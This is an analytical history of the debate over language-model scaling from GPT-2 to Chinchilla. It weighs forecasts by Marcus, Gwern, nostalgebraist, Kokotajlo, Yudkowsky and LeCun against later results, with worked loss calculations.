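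The announcement was a false alarm about what GPT-2 itself would do in 2019, but a harmless model can still be a major advance or a sign of much better models to come. People who thought OpenAI was seeking publicity had some reason to distrust the samples it chose, but the test scores in the paper did not depend on OpenAI's motives.

### The dispute over what GPT-2 meant

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote about GPT-2 within days. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he described the brain as largely a prediction machine that completes "Luke, I am your ___" before the reader consciously thinks about it. His next essay, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", argued that a system trained only to predict text had picked up skills such as translation and summarising because they helped it predict. A machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 was a brute-force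 pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people blend up their experience too, only more finely.

Alexander gave no date or probability, and a "step" could be any size. But he identified the cause correctly, had no inside information, and published his view more than a year before GPT-3. He noticed that one simple kind of training had produced several skills, which mattered more than how good any of them were.

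Most critics concentrated on the quality of the writing. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin, a writer who worked in machine learning, went through GPT-2's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns that had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. She thought readers who found such text convincing had been skimming. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, a thread started by latkes (2019) on the discussion site MetaFilter, one reader found it depressing that there was "no big new idea". The reader was right that there wasn't one, but this was also a reason to expect rapid progress, because OpenAI could build a larger model without waiting for a new idea.

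In the forum thread *Implications of GPT-2*, the original poster suggested that if a later version could pass a Turing test, people might use it to do the work of AI safety researchers. A commenter replied that GPT-2 was not a step towards passing a strong version of the test.

In January 2020, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, published the most thorough criticism, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in The Gradient. Marcus praised the model's fluency, but when he asked how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another, he got the answer five. GPT-2 got about 21% right on a small set of such questions that he had written. Sutskever had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people understand plenty of sentences they could not have predicted, so prediction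 is only one part of comprehension. He concluded that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches".

Marcus described GPT-2 accurately, but his conclusion did not follow. To show that the approach had reached its limit, he needed evidence that larger models were no better than smaller ones, and Radford and colleagues had found that they were better. His argument about perfect prediction also left open what an imperfect predictor might learn. A model that correctly predicts the number of trophies in thousands of different stories has to do something like counting them. Later language models, still pretrained to predict text, answered such questions easily.

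### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected disagreements of this kind. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that no result short of general intelligence itself would get experts to agree that it was near.

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. He thought people in a group stay put because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them moving because everyone hears it and knows leaving is acceptable, even though most alarms are false.

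Yudkowsky argued that AI results would never work this way, because anyone could say that the latest one only showed the task to be easier than it had seemed. They would often be right, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He added that researchers judge the distance to general intelligence by how hard their work feels with current tools, and it will always feel hard because they are paid to work on hard problems. He also noted that in 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Such stories show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, since nobody collects the predictions that proved accurate.

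Yudkowsky had asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. One named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". That forecast was narrowly correct. The two years ended around the start of 2019, GPT-2 scored about 71% that February, and another system passed 90% before the end of the year.

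Constantin replied in the comments that the lack of visible progress was at least weak evidence that general intelligence was far away. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, and she expected that strong AI would need new theoretical ideas as well as larger systems. This was the kind of model Yudkowsky said was missing, but she gave too little weight to the transformer, which had been published four months earlier.

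"Beyond Fire Alarms", a 2021 essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, was the best reply. Grace doubted that people in a smoky room are only waiting for permission. She argued that they also respond to accumulating evidence, to conversation, and to respected people who openly say they are worried, all of which can happen without a single decisive event. Events since then support both Grace and the argument she was answering. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other researchers signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, so it had become respectable to voice that worry, but they still did not agree on when it might happen.

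Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be a general intelligence. In 2022, ChatGPT seemed smart to many people but still failed at much ordinary work, which gave the public years of warning that he had not expected.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but then somebody beat them with search or learning, general methods that improved as computing became cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

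The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people were still supplying knowledge. LeCun and others had built knowledge of images into the design of convolutional networks, and people also choose the data and the labels. Brooks added that computing might not keep getting cheaper as it had. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, argued that compute is of little use without data, which is scarce for problems such as rare diseases.

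Both objections were sound, and neither contradicted Sutton's history. The Baidu curves supported Sutton because better designs did not change how fast errors fell, and they supported Welling because the improvement came from data. Sutton had also picked cases where general methods had already won, and his essay gave no date and did not mention GPT-2. People later cited it as a forecast of large language models, but Sutton said in 2025 that these models might not be an example of the lesson, since they depend so heavily on human-written text.

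### The scaling laws of January 2020

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how far the company's approach could go. With guidance from Amodei, the researchers trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and compute), as long as the other two were not limiting it. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by 16%, and ten times as much data lowered it by 20%. Making the network deeper or wider changed the loss by only a few percent if the total number of parameters stayed the same.

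For compute, spent in the best way they could find, the formula was

loss = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

where *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.891, so **ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%**. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (bits per token) | Typical probability given to the correct token |
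|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 3.42 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 3.05 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.71 | 15.2% |

These gains look small for the money, but they were valuable because OpenAI could calculate them in advance, which made a large training run more like an engineering project than a gamble. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues made a specific and correct prediction when they wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better".

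Kaplan and colleagues were less accurate about how to use the compute. They advised putting most of any increase into a larger model. For each tenfold increase in compute, the model would grow about fivefold while the data only doubled. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that data should grow as fast as the model. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

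GPT-4 provided a later test. Outside estimates put its training compute at more than 200,000 petaflop/s-days. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after training began, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The formula now included a constant for the loss that no model can remove, because some text is unpredictable.

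### What the formula left out

Nobody could use the formula to predict which new abilities a model would have. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, which can look steady for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

This is because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that a model can get right only by doing arithmetic. A model that guesses among ten digits has a loss of 3.32 bits on each of these tokens, and one that can add has almost none. Learning to add would therefore lower the average loss by about 0.0003 bits, far too little to notice on a curve at around 3 bits.

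Small improvements in accuracy per token can also produce a sudden rise in accuracy on whole answers. If an answer requires 20 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 95% per token, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%.

Predicting abilities has remained harder than predicting loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that as models grow, some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. They trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier results, and across 66 tasks its average error was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But this method needs some results on a task, and in January 2020 nobody had any for the abilities that the next model would have.

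## The reception of GPT-3, 2020

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which described GPT-3. The model had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. The researchers also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, to see how much size mattered for each task. Loss continued to follow a power law, with only small deviations, as compute increased another hundredfold.

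### What the paper reported

Developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. A prompt might give the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania in question-and-answer form, then ask for the capital of Brazil. A model that predicts text well will continue with "Brasília". The model's parameters do not change, so it keeps nothing from the examples afterwards. The researchers typically gave 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read at once, and compared the results with those for one example or none.

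| Test | No examples | One | Many | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Eight language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |

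GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. But when about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right only 52% of the time.

A bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore rescored it on the questions that did not overlap with that data, and most results barely changed. They also searched the data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, suggested that it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them from memory.

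OpenAI had announced GPT-2 with a public warning. Gwern Branwen noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 came with no blog post or press campaign, and that researchers showed little interest. OpenAI's web page for the GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, has only the abstract and a list of names. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, even dates GPT-3 to July 2020, when outsiders were already posting examples of its output.

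### "GPT-3: a disappointing paper"

Nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language processing and ran a chatbot based on GPT-2, published one of the first detailed reviews within days. The blogger called Brown and colleagues' work "about the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020", arguing that GPT-2 had already shown what a much larger transformer could do and that GPT-3 only repeated the point with bigger numbers.

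The blogger nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2 already understood a great deal, but doubted the evidence that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, most of the benefit of examples came from the first one, so the model did not seem to be learning much from the rest. In the arithmetic tests, the researchers gave GPT-3 fifty solved problems before each question, and nostalgebraist asked what it could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first forty-nine. If GPT-3 had learned addition from its training text, the examples only showed it which task to do. If it could work out arbitrary rules from examples, that would be remarkable, but the researchers should have tested this with invented arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else.

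The review by nostalgebraist picked out a test that Brown and colleagues had treated as minor, in which GPT-3 read the definition of a made-up word and used it in a sentence. GPT-3 did this acceptably for all five words it was given, and nostalgebraist wondered why nobody had tried hundreds.

But the criticism of few-shot learning was too broad. Examples made a large difference on artificial tasks, such as removing inserted symbols, that were unlikely to appear in GPT-3's training data. nostalgebraist overlooked a graph showing this on first reading, and later found it only moderately impressive.

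The practical objection was that spending a few days preparing labelled data and fine-tuning a much smaller model would give better results than any prompt. The blogger expected that fine-tuning would "always be preferred" as a tool for people.

### Whether the jumps were signal or noise

In the comments, a reader called dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size before seeing the results. Nostalgebraist answered that the prediction would have been lower loss, similar improvement on other tasks, and a large remaining gap between prompting and fine-tuning. dxu thought this too vague to test, and suspected the paper seemed unsurprising only because nostalgebraist had never committed to a specific expectation.

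nostalgebraist and dxu then argued about the graphs. nostalgebraist found some curves discouraging because they had flattened out well below the scores of fine-tuned systems, and others because they were too noisy to show a trend. dxu replied that a flat curve could mean either that the method was unsuited to the task or that the models were still too small. As evidence for the second possibility, dxu listed eight tasks on which scores had stayed flat or erratic and then risen sharply. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and said most of these rises were indistinguishable from noise.

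The scores in the paper's appendix settle much of this. The last column below shows the gain from the second-largest model to the largest, divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. A ratio below about 2 could easily be luck, especially if someone picked the most striking graphs from dozens.

| Task | Questions | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion | Gain ÷ standard error |
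|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 2,000 | under 10% | 80.2% | over 60 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 10,000 | 27.3% | 67.2% | about 60 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 3,270 | 70.2% | 77.5% | 6.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, round 3) | 1,500 | about 34% | 40.2% | over 3 |
| The same, an easier set (RTE) | 277 | 60.6% | 72.9% | 3.1 |
| The same, a small set (CB) | 56 | 66.1% | 82.1% | 2.0 |
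| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 104 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |

nostalgebraist was right about CB, where the apparent leap amounts to nine questions, and about WSC, where the largest model did no better than the next one down. dxu was right about arithmetic and symbol removal, which chance cannot explain. BoolQ and RTE improved, but not suddenly. The last step in size was thirteenfold, while most earlier steps were only about twofold, so even a steady trend would show a large final gain. On both tasks, the models had gained about as much between 760 million and 13 billion parameters.

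Small gains in per-digit accuracy can produce such jumps, so the jumps did not prove that a new kind of reasoning had appeared. But the arithmetic scores supported dxu's main point that a flat curve is weak evidence of a limit. On two-digit addition, models of every size up to 1.3 billion parameters scored between 2% and 5%, but GPT-3 scored 100%. Anyone who had seen only the smaller models' results would have concluded that language models could not learn to add.

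### Kokotajlo's numbers

In a comment on the review, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, said that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that larger models would be more capable, and had now confirmed it. The paper raised his confidence that language models could be scaled up from about 60% to 90%. It also raised his probability of "some sort of transformative AI" within five years from about 20% to 30%. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

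The first change multiplies the odds by six, from 1.5:1 to 9:1, and the second by only 1.7. Kokotajlo therefore took the paper as strong evidence that the method would go further and much weaker evidence about when it would transform society.

Scaling did continue, so raising the first probability gained him 0.58 bits under the logarithmic score. On most definitions, transformative AI had not arrived when the five years ended in May 2025, so raising the second lost him 0.19 bits. His net gain was 0.39 bits, although he had not defined either event precisely enough for a strict test.

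### Gwern's essay

Gwern thought the same graphs showed that the method was nowhere near its limits, and admitted that this surprised him. He had expected the benefits of size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, and thought other companies' recent models already showed signs of this. GPT-3 was well past that size, and performance was still improving in line with the earlier trend.

He was most struck by how crude the system was. GPT-3 used a two-year-old design, learned only from text, could read only a few pages at a time, and had cost a few million dollars to train. Researchers knew how to improve all of this, and governments and large companies could afford to spend far more.

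Gwern also explained why predicting text might lead to general ability. A program that knows nothing needs 8 bits to specify each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning vocabulary to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to keep track of things like which characters in a story are dead, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. A model learns these last because they so rarely matter.

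He had known this argument for years without finding it convincing, because it did not indicate how large a model would have to be. The necessary model might have been too large for anyone ever to build. For him, GPT-3 was the first good evidence that people could afford to build one large enough.

Gwern kept revising the essay, so not all of it dates from May 2020, but he clearly wrote the main argument that year, well before most later models appeared.

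### The extrapolation and its units

To estimate what a larger model might achieve, Gwern took a formula from Brown and colleagues' paper:

loss = 2.57 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸

where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives 2.57 × 0.675, or 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give 1.24. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had nearly halved it.

But this comparison mixes two units. GPT-2's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and Gwern got 3.3 from log₂ 10, which is a figure in bits. The formula from Brown and colleagues is almost certainly in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. They do not name their unit, but it can be checked against the earlier OpenAI formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which gives 2.71 bits at 1,000 petaflop/s-days. The new formula gives 1.84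 for the same amount of compute. That equals 2.66 bits if it is in nats, close to the earlier figure, but is about a third below that figure if it is already in bits.

| | Nats per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| A thousand times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.80 |

In either unit, GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's, about half the improvement Gwern described. The 25% figure is approximate because OpenAI measured the two models on different collections of text.

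The mistake does not affect his forecast of a further fall of almost 30%, because both values behind that forecast come from the same formula. Correcting the mistake strengthens his argument. He thought GPT-3's new abilities had come with a 50% fall in loss, so the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a smaller improvement than the last. If they came with a fall of only 25%, the next improvement would be slightly larger than the last.

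Gwern also guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute, or about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. He called this extrapolation irresponsible. It was a poor guide to cost because developers later made models much more capable through fine-tuning, better data and longer reasoning, which the formula doesn't include.

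### Why Google did not build it first

Google had more computing power than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, but Gwern thought it lacked the belief that scaling would work. In his view, Google Brain, one of its two main AI groups, focused on research it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. He thought DeepMind, the other group, expected to reach general intelligence by working out the brain's abilities one at a time, and would spend heavily only after finding the right algorithm for each.

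Money probably wasn't what stopped DeepMind, given how much compute it had already used on AlphaGo Zero. But Gwern was judging the beliefs of two large organisations from their publications and their researchers' posts on Twitter. He also described a difference in incentives that could by itself explain much of the outcome. DeepMind had secure funding and could be patient, while OpenAI could not win by DeepMind's methods and so had little to lose by betting on a different one.

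In October 2020, Gwern noted that no other organisation had published a comparable model and took this as a sign that competitors were still dismissing the idea. DeepMind had finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, by that December but did not announce it for another year. Outsiders could not tell whether a company was uninterested or working in private.

### The summer of 2020

In June, OpenAI began giving selected outsiders access to GPT-3 through an online service. The next month, the developer Sharif Shameem posted a video of a tool that used it to turn a plain description of a web page into working code, and thousands of people shared similar demonstrations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 sometimes made "very silly mistakes", but called it an early glimpse of how AI would change the world. He was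 right about both the hype and the promise, though he had an interest in promoting the latter.

Users soon found that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the prompt. The programmer Kevin Lacker asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 answered two. Others then found that it would reject most nonsense questions if the prompt included an example of doing so. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 received numbers in irregular chunks of digits, and that adding commas made it much better at five-digit sums. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on the word-meaning test, but one reader of nostalgebraist's post reported that someone had closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt. A low score could therefore result from the prompt rather than a lack of ability, which was another reason to distrust the flat curves.

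On 22 August, Gary Marcus, who had criticised GPT-2 in January, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known attack on GPT-3, in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their tests. In one test, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model was "not a reliable interpreter of the world", and that more data would make such systems more fluent but not trustworthy.

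Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, and reliability remained a problem for years. As a forecast, their article had the same weakness as Marcus's essay on GPT-2, because it ignored the scores that Brown and colleagues had published for eight model sizes. Later models easily handled stories like the article's example about mixing cranberry and grape juice.

### How the readings turned out

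| Reader | Claim in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist | Larger models would keep getting better at predicting text | Right |
| nostalgebraist | Prompted models were unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned ones on many tasks | Mostly wrong. On DROP, a reading test, GPT-3 scored 36.5 and the best fine-tuned system 89.1. GPT-4 scored 80.9 with three examples |
| nostalgebraist | People would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting | Wrong for nearly all users after 2022 |
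| Kokotajlo | Language models could be scaled up (90%) | Right |
| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI was within five years (30%) | Had not arrived by May 2025, on most definitions |
| Gwern | Much larger training runs were affordable and worthwhile | Right. GPT-4 used over 50 times GPT-3's compute |
| Gwern | An arms race was unlikely | Wrong |
| Gwern | Nobody he knew of had predicted the result quantitatively | Fair for abilities, but Kaplan and colleagues had predicted the loss |

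In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of his criticisms, but withdrew the line about the least interesting paper and said that OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 as a service had "blindsided" him. He had understood the technology well, but had wrongly assumed that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompts in practice and that OpenAI was using them only to illustrate what the model knew.

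Nostalgebraist's mistake about prompting was also smaller than it looks. Developers fine-tuned later chatbots to follow instructions before people used them by typing requests, and he had written that transformers would need a better way of being queried, such as fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues had also warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning and adding images. OpenAI later did all three. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, a commenter who claimed no expertise suggested combining GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, with rewards drawn from conversations with millions of users, which is fairly close to how developers later improved chatbots.

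All three readers were looking at the same published graphs, so none needed inside information. Gwern's reading was the most accurate about where the technology was going, though it partly corrected his own earlier doubts. His main difference from nostalgebraist was that he compared GPT-3 with what the same method might do with more money and a few obvious fixes, while nostalgebraist compared it with the best specialised systems of 2020.

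### Gwern's forecasts of 2022

By the end of 2020, opinion had changed. Brown and colleagues presented their paper on 7 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where it won a best-paper award. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern recalled that researchers who had scoffed at the paper were by then calling the result obvious. Gwern was hardly neutral, but his account is consistent with hindsight bias.

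In the 2022 essay, Gwern also made forecasts for the next two years, and he later added notes on how some had turned out. He expected video to be the next medium AI would learn to generate and thought somebody would get around to music, and both happened. He expected large image models to become resistant to pictures designed to fool them, but researchers largely abandoned that line of work before anyone could tell whether he was right. He predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, but by May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week.

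Gwern also thought the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals rushed out their own chatbots. He later called the prediction his "most important wrong prediction". As with his earlier prediction about an arms race, he had a good idea of what larger models would be able to do, but underestimated how quickly companies would act once a competitor had demonstrated it.

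## Disputes over whether larger language models would keep improving, 2021–2024

By 2021, few people who had looked at the graphs doubted that larger models would predict text better. The disagreement was about whether better prediction would make a model noticeably more intelligent, and how much larger the model would have to be.

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the disagreement more clearly than anyone else. The blogger, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, wrote the essay in July and published it unfinished in November. It breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

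1. Loss will keep falling as companies add compute and data.
2. It could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had found every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in size makes a model smarter by an amount that matters.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. Gwern Branwen had once had the same doubt, because the first three steps don't show how large a model would have to be, but GPT-3 had persuaded him.

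In nostalgebraist's view, most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, and extra size only made the same abilities more reliable. The essay's testable claim was that future models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". They would get better at sounding as if they reasoned abstractly, but "little will come of it". In GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore died and then turned up in the hospital wing. nostalgebraist expected such mistakes to be rarer with GPT-4 but just as absurd.

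The claim about reasoning was wrong. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in about the bottom tenth. A later reanalysis lowered GPT-4's rank, but the gap between the two models remained large. nostalgebraist was closer to right about reliability and in predicting that people would use such models to automate routine language work.

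The essay also gave a good reason why prompts can understate a model's abilities: developers train it to continue text, including text by confused or ignorant people. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same tasks. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had revealed, or a 500-fold increase in size had achieved almost nothing. nostalgebraist wrote that nobody knew which was true, but within months there was good evidence for the first explanation.

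### Whether GPT-3 was a jump

Also in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends, with a slightly worse version appearing before any important system. Yudkowsky expected sudden changes that nobody could predict by extending past trends. Each thought GPT-3 supported his view.

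One participant in the discussion plotted years of results on a standard test of text prediction and found that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress. Gwern objected that people did not care about the prediction score for its own sake, and that nobody looking at it in 2018 had said at what point a model would begin to learn from examples in its prompt, write programs or become worth paying for.

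Christiano's side had two good replies. GPT-3's abilities had not refuted the belief in smooth trends, because hardly anyone who held it had predicted that those abilities would not appear. It was also suspicious that whatever supposedly jumped was always hard to measure. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, and asked Yudkowsky to name something measurable that would jump. Yudkowsky answered that the events he cared about were milestones, which are hard to define even afterwards. The two eventually agreed on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

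Later evidence supports Christiano on measured performance. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford found that many apparent jumps came from scoring answers as either right or wrong. When they gave partial credit, those jumps became steady improvement. But a partly correct answer doesn't help a user who needs a correct one. Yudkowsky's complaint about prediction also still stands. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

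### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put numbers on his reaction to GPT-3, tried to describe the milestones themselves. In August 2021 he wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of the next five years. He described what 2022 would probably be like, assumed it had happened, and did the same for 2023 and each later year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

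| Year in the story | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies fine-tune models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the hype is "insane" | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and the hype arrived |
| 2024 | The chip shortage begins to ease | It got worse |
| 2024 | AI-written propaganda spreads widely | There was much less than he feared |
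| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero played at about that level in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size than about "making them run longer" before they answer | OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | They did |

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 through 2024: 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that the largest training run by 2024 would use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than three times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

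The grades are one reader's opinion, and some predictions were easy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander goes further and declares that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions. Alexander was by then working with him on another forecast. Kokotajlo was more modest in an interview by Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had been rather lucky with the exact years, and had asked what the "obvious next step" was for existing technology. For example, a model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, and several such models can check one another's work.

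Kokotajlo also expected better training methods and better data, including more careful data selection, to cut the compute needed for a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured such gains by combining each year's public training methods with each year's public data. In its small models, switching from 2019 to 2025 data made compute 12 times as effective, while switching to the newer methods made it 3.7 times as effective.

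His mistakes were mostly about institutions and machinery. He overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories and how eagerly political groups would use AI to persuade people. He also wrote that self-driving cars were not coming soon, a mistake Gwern also made a year later.

### LeCun's table and Marcus's wall

Yann LeCun, who had correctly called AlexNet a turning point in 2012, was much more doubtful about language models. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

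ChatGPT could answer the question correctly by the end of the year. Its model had learned from text and human feedback, and nearly all of its training text dated from before the interview, so it had not read the answer there. People often write about cups on trays and luggage on trolleys, and a model that has to predict what comes next in such stories can learn the rule they have in common, even if no text states it. LeCun had assumed that a model could learn a fact only if it was written down somewhere.

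In 2023 LeCun proposed a harder problem, in which seven gears form a ring, each engaged with its two neighbours. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none can turn. At least one user got the right answer from GPT-4 after telling it that the question came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. LeCun's broader view that text is a poor source of physical skill has held up better, as the slow progress of household robots suggests.

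Gary Marcus pointed out in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a Nautilus essay published on 10 March 2022, that scaling laws are observations and may stop holding, as Moore's law might. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", citing work by DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, which had improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures.

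The sentence is hedged with "may", but the title is a forecast, and it was wrong. Less than four weeks later, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters and much better reasoning scores. GPT-4 followed within a year.

Marcus was right about reliability for longer than most enthusiasts expected. Willison reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model in February 2025, gave false answers 37% of the time on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI had picked questions that earlier models got wrong, so the rate in ordinary use was lower, but a person who did not know an answer would usually have said so.

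Marcus proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by exact rules. Some later successful systems did this, such as DeepMind's proof-writing system AlphaProof, but they also used the large networks that he thought were near their limits.

### Chinchilla

The largest models of 2021 were performing below their potential because companies had made them too big and trained them on too little text, not because deep learning had hit a wall. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published on 29 March 2022, nineteen days after Marcus's essay.

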